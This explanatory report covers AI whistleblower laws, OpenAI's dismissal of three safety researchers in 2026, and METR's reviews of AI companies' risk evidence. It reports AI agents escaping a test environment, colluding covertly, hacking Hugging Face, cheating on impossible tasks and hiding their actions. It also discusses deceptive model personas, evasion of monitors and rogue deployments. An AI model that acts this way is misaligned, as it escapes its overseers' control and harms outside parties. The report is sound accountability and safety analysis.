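There is no minimum number of casualties and no list of ways the harm must occur. The red-teamer with the water-utility finding would therefore have a good case once the head of research had put off dealing with it. Sayidali and colleagues note that the "substantial and specific" standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts haven't required an imminent catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold say very speculative fears probably wouldn't qualify.

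According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would protect employees who report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. It would not protect reports to the media or watchdog groups. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department didn't act. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies. The bill would make contracts that waive these rights unenforceable, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not override them.

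Commentators disagree about whether the bill covers independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it does. Sayidali and colleagues treat contractors as an addition in a later version, which Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment had the best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress regards the defence bill as one it has to pass.

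Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. The bill has supporters in both parties, so it could still pass after the change of majority.

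Another proposal in Congress could weaken California's protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would replace state safety laws for frontier AI, including California's, with federal rules. Even if SB 53's ban on retaliation survived, employees could lose protection for reporting breaches of the law's safety rules, because those rules would no longer apply. Obernolte, who also introduced the House version of Grassley's bill with a Democratic colleague, said in September that the package could be ready for a House vote in December.

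### EU whistleblower law and the AI Act

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the act. The act's original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this protection. Each member country implements the directive through its own laws, so the details vary.

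The directive covers more people than SB 53. Besides employees, it protects self-employed contractors, people who work for contractors and suppliers, board members, former staff and job applicants. That would include a freelance red-teamer and probably an evaluator hired by the developer. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI thinks this would be useful around San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI.

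The directive covers dangers only when they involve a breach of the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the whole EU. A company that ignored a serious red-team finding might therefore be in breach. The red-teamer would have to connect her finding to one of the company's legal duties, but would not have to estimate how many deaths the risk could cause.

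She could report inside the company or to the authorities, including the EU AI Office, which has a whistleblower channel. Ganz and Koch, who advised on the channel, call it the first in the world to specialise in AI. The directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months.

Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, the directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. The protection applies if she has already reported the breach and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent danger to the public. It also applies if reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or be unlikely to succeed. Ganz and Koch don't recommend such a rule for the United States, because it would have no precedent there.

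A researcher in San Francisco would gain little from the directive. She could probably send the AI Office a report, but European employment law would be unlikely to help her if her employer dismissed her.

### When reporting risks is the job

Red-teamers are paid to find and report dangers, which can weaken their legal protection as whistleblowers. Lawyers call what employees say as part of their work "duty speech". If a red-teamer sues over her dismissal, the company can argue that her memo about a dangerous model was ordinary work, like her earlier memos, and not whistleblowing. If the court agrees, a colleague from the accounts department who passed on the same warning could have better protection than the red-teamer.

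A version of this argument has already succeeded in some courts against US government employees. Those courts required employees whose reports were part of their job to prove actual retaliation, which is harder than proving that a report was a contributing factor. In March 2026, Grassley announced a bill to restore the easier test, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. The bill would apply only to government workers.

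California's Section 1102.5 protects reports of illegality whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk has no such wording, and a company could argue that legislators left it out on purpose, so that reports made as part of the job aren't protected. An employee could convincingly reply that SB 53 protects only people whose job is to deal with these risks, so excluding those reports would leave the protection almost empty. A judge would still have to accept that argument.

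Ganz and Koch recommend that whistleblower laws explicitly protect reports made as part of normal duties, "without heightened scrutiny". A red-teamer would then have to prove no more than any other employee. Employers can reasonably object that someone who writes weekly risk reports will always have a recent one to cite if she is dismissed for poor work. The two-step burden of proof largely addresses this, because she must first show that a report contributed to her dismissal, and the company can then defend itself with good records of her poor work.

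The objection is stronger against another of their proposals, which is for AI laws to copy California's SB 497. That law presumes retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected acts. The employer can rebut the presumption with a legitimate reason, as CalCPA's *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024) explains, and the employee then has to prove retaliation. For a red-teamer who reports risks every week, the 90 days would never run out. Legislators could avoid this by starting the 90 days only when she warns of a danger that the law covers, not every time she reports a test result.

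### One finding, five recipients

Suppose a red-teamer finds that a new model gives amateurs expert-level help in making a nerve agent that could kill hundreds of people. Her company plans to launch it anyway, and as far as she knows, the launch is legal in the United States. The table shows whether each law would bar the company from punishing her for telling each of five recipients. In the first two columns, she is an employee in California. In the EU column, she works in an EU country and has reasonable grounds to think the launch would breach the AI Act.

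| Who she tells | SB 53 | Federal bill, if passed | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she uses the company's reporting procedure |
| The board | Probably, because the directors have authority over her | Probably, as an internal report | Yes, if she uses the company's reporting procedure |
| A regulator | Yes, if she tells the Attorney General or a federal authority | Yes, if it is one of the authorities the bill names | Yes, if it is a competent national authority or the EU AI Office |
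| An outside evaluator | No | No | Normally no |
| A journalist | No | No | Only in the limited cases where the directive allows public disclosure |

If she had reported the water-utility finding, every answer in the SB 53 column would be no, and the federal column would stay the same. If she were a contractor, SB 53 would again not protect her, but the EU directive still would.

Whether the law protects staff who speak to outside evaluators affects how well internal and external checks can work together. An evaluator may ask an internal red-teamer what worries her most about the model. If she answers honestly, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her, even if the company arranged the interview. Developers could solve this themselves by promising in writing not to punish staff for what they tell evaluators.

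Going to a journalist could also weaken an otherwise strong retaliation claim. If an employee had already reported to the Attorney General, that report would still be protected, but the company could say it dismissed her for the leak to the press.

### Trade secrets and secure recipients

Companies have good reasons to oppose an unlimited right to disclose. LawAI notes that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights and research secrets by hiring one employee who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. A public warning can also be dangerous. If the red-teamer published her nerve-agent tests to prove her point, she could show criminals how to get the same help. Bullock and Arnold, who support the federal bill, accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees take technical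 secrets to competitors without being punished.

They reply that the law can protect employees who report to trustworthy recipients without protecting leaks to anyone else. The federal bill covers only reports made inside the company or to appropriate government officials. LawAI suggests an official reporting channel with staff who are used to handling sensitive information, and thinks companies would worry less if it were the only channel with legal protection. SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests, and state officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before sharing a report with other parts of government.

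Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 also protects staff who report dangers that don't break any law. A red-teamer who included confidential test results in such a report might therefore be protected from dismissal but have no clear immunity from a trade secrets lawsuit. Ganz and Koch propose extending this immunity to every disclosure that a whistleblower law protects.

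A secure recipient must also be able to act on the report. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Officials may also lack the technical knowledge to judge a report. If they don't act, an employee in California has no protected way to warn the public, whereas the EU directive would let a colleague in Europe go to the press.

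## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. They deny it and claim that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

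OpenAI was already under pressure. In July, hundreds of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, although most news reports describe all three as researchers.

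### The leak about model design

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Staff can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, and OpenAI's researchers used it to work out what the agents had done to Hugging Face. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to preserve their ability to monitor models this way. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

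The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

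Greenblatt soon took on a second role when METR hired him as a contractor to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak complained inside OpenAI that METR wouldn't get enough access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

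On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told its staff it was investigating a leak.

### The phones, the dismissals and the letter

In September, OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, a setting that deletes messages after a chosen time. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

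The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on Thursday 1 October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak and OpenAI both wrote the following week that the dismissals had happened "last week", so they must have taken place between Monday 28 September and that Thursday. The examination of the phones must have taken place about a week earlier.

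The three then wrote a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI had the letter by 7 October, when one of its research leaders told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. The researchers published the letter on 8 October. OpenAI replied publicly on the morning of 9 October, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

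### OpenAI's account

OpenAI suspected that someone had given away part of the secret design of its models, which could decide who wins the commercial race. Anthropic also treats this information as especially sensitive. When it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, it told employees not to share model architectures because of the high risk of leaks.

The investigators had found that employees messaged the suspected leaker on an app that OpenAI says it hadn't approved, using a setting that deleted the messages. A company can't rule out a leak in messages it can no longer read, so it could reasonably decide not to trust those employees with its secrets, even without proof that they had shared any.

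An OpenAI spokeswoman said the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. In its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, it described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond the contents of the letter.

The same statement denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns, and says that OpenAI has never dismissed an employee for raising them. The researchers' public posts give this some support. While still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI tolerated harsh criticism from its staff for a while, though that doesn't prove it still did in late September.

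### The researchers' account

The three say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak says he heard only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, with no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

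All three researchers deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt also denies being The Information's source for any confidential information. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers wrote that they had stayed within "the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They do have a security benefit, since nobody can steal old messages from a lost phone if the app has already deleted them.

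Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting work, and she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it at once and told nobody what it said. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

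Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni called the stated grounds "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing. Both men had pushed for limits on new designs and more access for METR, which could have cost OpenAI money or exposed its secrets. But the timing fits OpenAI's account just as well. Anyone investigating a leak about a secret design would start with the people who had been campaigning against such designs and talking to outsiders about them.

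### Why outsiders can't tell who is right

To prove a leak, OpenAI would have to show what the researchers told Greenblatt. If they had described a model's design, publishing the evidence would give competitors the same description. It would also confirm which parts of The Information's article were true.

The researchers can't easily prove their innocence either. They would have to publish their chats, but messages between an OpenAI employee and METR's contractor about the Hugging Face logs probably contain confidential material even if nobody leaked anything. Some of the messages also no longer exist. METR and Redwood aren't neutral witnesses, because Greenblatt worked for Redwood during the investigation and METR has since hired him.

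OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. The newsletter thezvi, which is sceptical of the company, accepts that there may be legal, ethical and practical reasons for that. A company without good grounds for a dismissal could give the same explanation. According to thezvi, most outside commentators believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record in earlier disputes. That record is a reason to doubt the company's word, but it doesn't show what was in these chats.

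### How to tell a security dismissal from retaliation

OpenAI could help settle the question without exposing any secrets by publishing the rules it says the three broke and the date staff received them. A rule that employees must use approved apps for all company business would cover Korbak's Signal chats, but a general duty to protect confidential information would not have told him whether he could answer METR's contractor on Signal. OpenAI's statement that Signal "wasn't approved" does not show whether anyone had forbidden it. There may also have been a clear rule that most people ignored, in which case OpenAI's "clear policies" and the researchers' "working norms" could both be accurate.

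Written reasons would commit OpenAI to one explanation. So far it has cited mishandled information, a breach of trust and a pattern of misconduct. These descriptions are compatible but so broad that almost any detail could fit them later. OpenAI could give each researcher a private letter listing the messages or actions it objected to, which would reveal little that the recipient didn't already know. The company's lawyers might still object, because the recipient could use the letter in court or publish parts of it.

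OpenAI's treatment of other employees would be more informative. The security team questioned people other than the three. If some of them had used Signal with outsiders in the same way and kept their jobs, the researchers' outspokenness would be a more likely explanation for the dismissals. If OpenAI had also dismissed people for similar breaches who had never criticised it, its own account would be more credible. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, so it must have decided that the researchers' actions were something worse. Its records of other cases could show whether it applied that standard evenly. Even if it did, safety researchers would be dismissed more often than other staff, because they deal with more outsiders in their work.

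None of this evidence is public, so somebody independent would have to examine it. OpenAI's own security team carried out the investigation, which the company has called thorough. A retired judge, or a head of internal audit who reports to the board, could read the surviving chats, the rules and the files on comparable cases under a duty of confidentiality. The reviewer could then publish a short finding on whether the evidence supported dismissal, without describing any model. The Safety and Security Committee, which received the researchers' letter, would be an obvious body to commission the review.

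The reviewer might find that both accounts are partly true. A manager who is tired of an employee's warnings may act on a real breach he would have forgiven in someone else. The two-step burden of proof in California's SB 53 is meant for cases of mixed motives, but it helps only an employee whose report the law protects.

### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was not clear at first what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the "superalignment" team, which studied how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises his account. He says he wrote a memo warning that spies, especially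 from the Chinese Communist Party, could steal the company's model weights and research secrets. After a major security incident, he says, he shared the memo with the board, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. He also says that OpenAI questioned him before his dismissal about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. Unlike the three researchers dismissed in 2026, he says OpenAI told him exactly which action he was dismissed for, so outsiders could assess the reason, though only from his description.

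The senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 was accused of sex discrimination, not leaking, and she denies it. If the accusation is true, the company had a duty to the person she mistreated, and her earlier objection to a product launch shouldn't have protected her. If it is false, it damaged her reputation even more than an accusation of carelessness with documents would have. Outsiders can't check this accusation either, because the evidence concerns the treatment of a colleague, who may have good reasons to want privacy.

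In all three disputes, OpenAI acted against someone who had recently raised concerns about safety or security, and cited misconduct as the reason. This pattern would fit a company that punishes critics, but safety staff raise concerns so often that almost any dismissal of one will follow a recent warning. Judging the pattern would require comparing how often OpenAI dismisses safety staff with how often it dismisses other employees who have similar access to secrets.

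### The California Attorney General's lawsuit

The dismissals attracted the attention of lawmakers, but the main legal action that followed was about the Hugging Face attack. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly because of allegedly misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance through unsafe development and testing. Neither claim depends on why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, so the court may never have to decide that question.

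The suit does concern the conditions in which OpenAI's staff work. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on an "internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also quotes a warning from current and former employees that people could lose control of AI "in the very near term". No court has yet ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

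The state will probably need insiders to prove what the culture was like. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding detailed information about its security incidents, and that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. An employee who gives information to Bonta's office would generally have better legal protection than one who gives the same information to METR.

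### The effect on contact with evaluators

Korbak says former colleagues have told the three of being afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns now. According to Wang, the message to OpenAI's staff was that they "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations, and that its staff debate safety every day. The evidence of fear comes second-hand from people in dispute with the company, and nobody has measured how common the fear is. Thezvi notes that OpenAI's employees had not commented publicly on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, known too little, or preferred to keep out of a legal dispute.

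Still, the dismissals could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for them. Unless employees know exactly what the three did wrong, they can't simply avoid doing the same. If they know only that it involved outsiders and sensitive information, they will find it safest to avoid outsiders altogether.

Suppose an evaluator investigating an incident asks an engineer whether the logs she received are complete, and he knows they aren't. Before the dismissals, he might have told her so at once. Now he has to consider whether he is using an approved app and whether the existence of the other logs is confidential. He can protect himself by referring her to the legal department, which may take two weeks to send a careful answer. If the evaluator has only three weeks to investigate, she may have to write her report without the missing logs.

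The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to greatly reduce outside auditors' access. OpenAI did sign agreements with four outside assessors in November, so it has not given up on outside evaluation. But a contract with an evaluator doesn't establish what individual engineers may say to that evaluator. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. News reports from October mention no new OpenAI rules on this and no lawsuit by the researchers.

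Such rules can be simple. Under Anthropic's instructions on METR, employees are to share information except in certain named categories, so they don't have to guess about everything else. A company could add an approved messaging system that keeps records, a person who must answer doubtful questions within a day, and a written promise not to punish anyone who follows the procedure in good faith. If a secret leaked, the company could check the records to see who had disclosed it, and an employee who had done nothing wrong could use them to prove it.

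## METR's reviews of company evidence and the terms it worked under

METR, the evaluator that the dismissed OpenAI researchers had dealt with, began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. It can afford to turn down fees from AI companies, but it can't buy access to their evidence. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Since October 2025, METR has obtained unpublished evidence by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, assessing four companies for a single report, and investigating an incident inside OpenAI. Its access deepened over that time, but its freedom to publish did not increase steadily.

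METR also limits what its staff can say about AI companies. The policy excerpted in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) allows them to comment only on the basis of public information. Except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to some level of ability. The policy also treats confirming that METR lacks access to something as a mistake, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to. These rules probably make companies more willing to share secrets. But a METR researcher who sees something alarming has few ways to warn the public except through an official report, on whatever terms METR has agreed with the company.

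### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

On 28 October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for possible future duties under its safety policy. The report examines the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and rates it as very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

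METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the internal documents and data that Anthropic provided:

- the full report, without redactions
- a draft of the internal review, also without redactions
- samples of data from Anthropic's tests of whether the model behaved as intended
- the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that its model Claude Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold in the safety policy

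METR also questioned Anthropic's staff in writing and in interviews. It asked how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors and what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early versions of the model. It asked, too, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. An outsider can ask this without risking a job, but the company can only disclose complaints it knows about.

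Near the start of the review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm them. METR could not publish the answers. Such a checklist is not proof by itself, but a company takes a bigger risk by giving a false answer in writing than by leaving a fact out of a report.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove. METR judged them by four criteria, which it used again in 2026:

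1. **Scope:** What kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
2. **Justification:** Does METR agree with the reasons the company gave in public?
3. **Balance:** Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. **Materiality:** Does any removed passage matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

The fourth criterion is especially useful to readers, who can see that a passage is missing but not whether it was important. In 2025 Anthropic removed technical details about its training methods, the differences between its models and the state of its internal research, and marked each gap in the text. METR found this reasonable but asked for a summary of the hidden evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, because METR's own conclusion relied on that evidence.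 The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power between models, but it left out the estimate itself. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence METR used but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one passage removed to protect "intellectual property" was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. These small corrections suggest that METR compared each passage with the reason for its removal. The public would have had less reason to believe the same review if Anthropic's employees had done it.

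The criteria cover only text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not review whether each of those answers should also have been public. A company can avoid an awkward redaction by leaving the information out of its report from the start.

### How private answers changed the findings

An early version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then revised its report and answered other points directly, so the published review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. The revisions improved the report, but they also meant readers could not see most of the mistakes METR had found.

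METR's next reviews, published in March 2026, made this process easier to follow. They covered two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version, and promised another review if further changes affected its opinions.

The March review also notes where private information led METR to drop or soften an objection. For example, Anthropic had run an automated scan to test whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that in a basic check by staff, these didn't look more worrying than the rest. After seeing this and other results, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

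Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another private answer, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less good at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic's staff already knew about the problems but the risk report omitted them, and METR included them in its review.

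METR gave its harshest judgement on 8 May 2026. METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating research and development did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

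METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. This is a serious criticism because a company that reaches the right conclusion from bad evidence may get the next one wrong. METR again reviewed an updated version, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) repeats that the section does not adequately support its conclusion.

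By then the model had been on the market for months. In March METR had written that it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because people had already been using it for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is relevant, but it isn't available when a company decides whether to launch.

The autumn reviews also came well after the report they examined. Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document, on 14 August. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the automated R&D section on 5 November, about ten and twelve weeks later. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and was less sure of its rating for automated R&D because its best tests had become too easy for the models. The report also covers chemical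 and biological weapons, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains. METR lists no review of that part, which is outside its main field, so Anthropic would need a different outside reviewer for it.

### The Frontier Risk Report pilot

When METR reviews a risk report, the company has already chosen the questions and written the first answer. METR had more control over its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The report examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly resistant to security and monitoring. The pilot assessed companies rather than individual models, so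 it didn't depend on the timing of a launch.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited chains of thought. It also provided confidential information about its models' capabilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, for information, not for approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments.

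Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. In the pilot, a company could withhold facts about itself but had no right to veto METR's conclusions, which made METR more independent. METR could still use a confidential fact in forming its judgement, even if it had to leave that fact out.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective decision. It also admits that the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, without any notice in the report.

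A company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved confidential information for publication. Four companies appear in the report, and outsiders can't tell whether a fifth started and then left. METR's confidentiality rules would make it hard for staff to tell them. If the companies with the worst results were the most likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it is. The right to leave may also have given companies some leverage in talks about what METR could publish, even if none of them left.

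METR says that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement calls. This need was one reason it offered the silent exit. It also led METR to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and to avoid inviting comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, as many careful authors would anyway. The missing comparisons are a greater loss, because METR had reviewed four companies and could have told the public which one was lagging.

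### Six days at OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face grew out of a hacking test in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 28 July, METR set out what an independent investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR mainly wanted to know what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment had produced them. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation.

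*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for METR, and Greenblatt, a METR contractor from Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days in OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

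The agreement limited the reviewers to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents received, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The answer was yes, which was fairly convenient for OpenAI because outside researchers had designed the test. Those researchers estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

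The review's scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, although METR had considered this one of the central questions. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, so METR could not investigate the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which had begun in May, or their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

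OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But it couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. METR didn't get access similar to an employee's until later, at Anthropic. The team also couldn't run new tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too.

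METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It needed the models because three people could not read over a thousand transcripts in six days, when many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. METR could have paid for this use from its own funds, but it also needed OpenAI to raise METR's usage limit tenfold and switch off filters that blocked work on hacking, and payment alone would not have been enough to get those changes.

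The team used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, even though about 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The team saw no sign that the model had deliberately lied in its analysis but could not rule it out. The short OpenAI visits made this problem worse because they left the team little time to check the model's work by hand.

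OpenAI agreed from the outset that the team could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. The team stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had not removed anything else important to the team's conclusions, except where noted.

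The companies in the Frontier Risk Report pilot could withhold non-public facts too, but that report drew partly on public evidence and METR's tests of public models. Most of what the team knew about the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's right to remove non-public information applied to most of what the team could report.

### What outsiders and staff contributed

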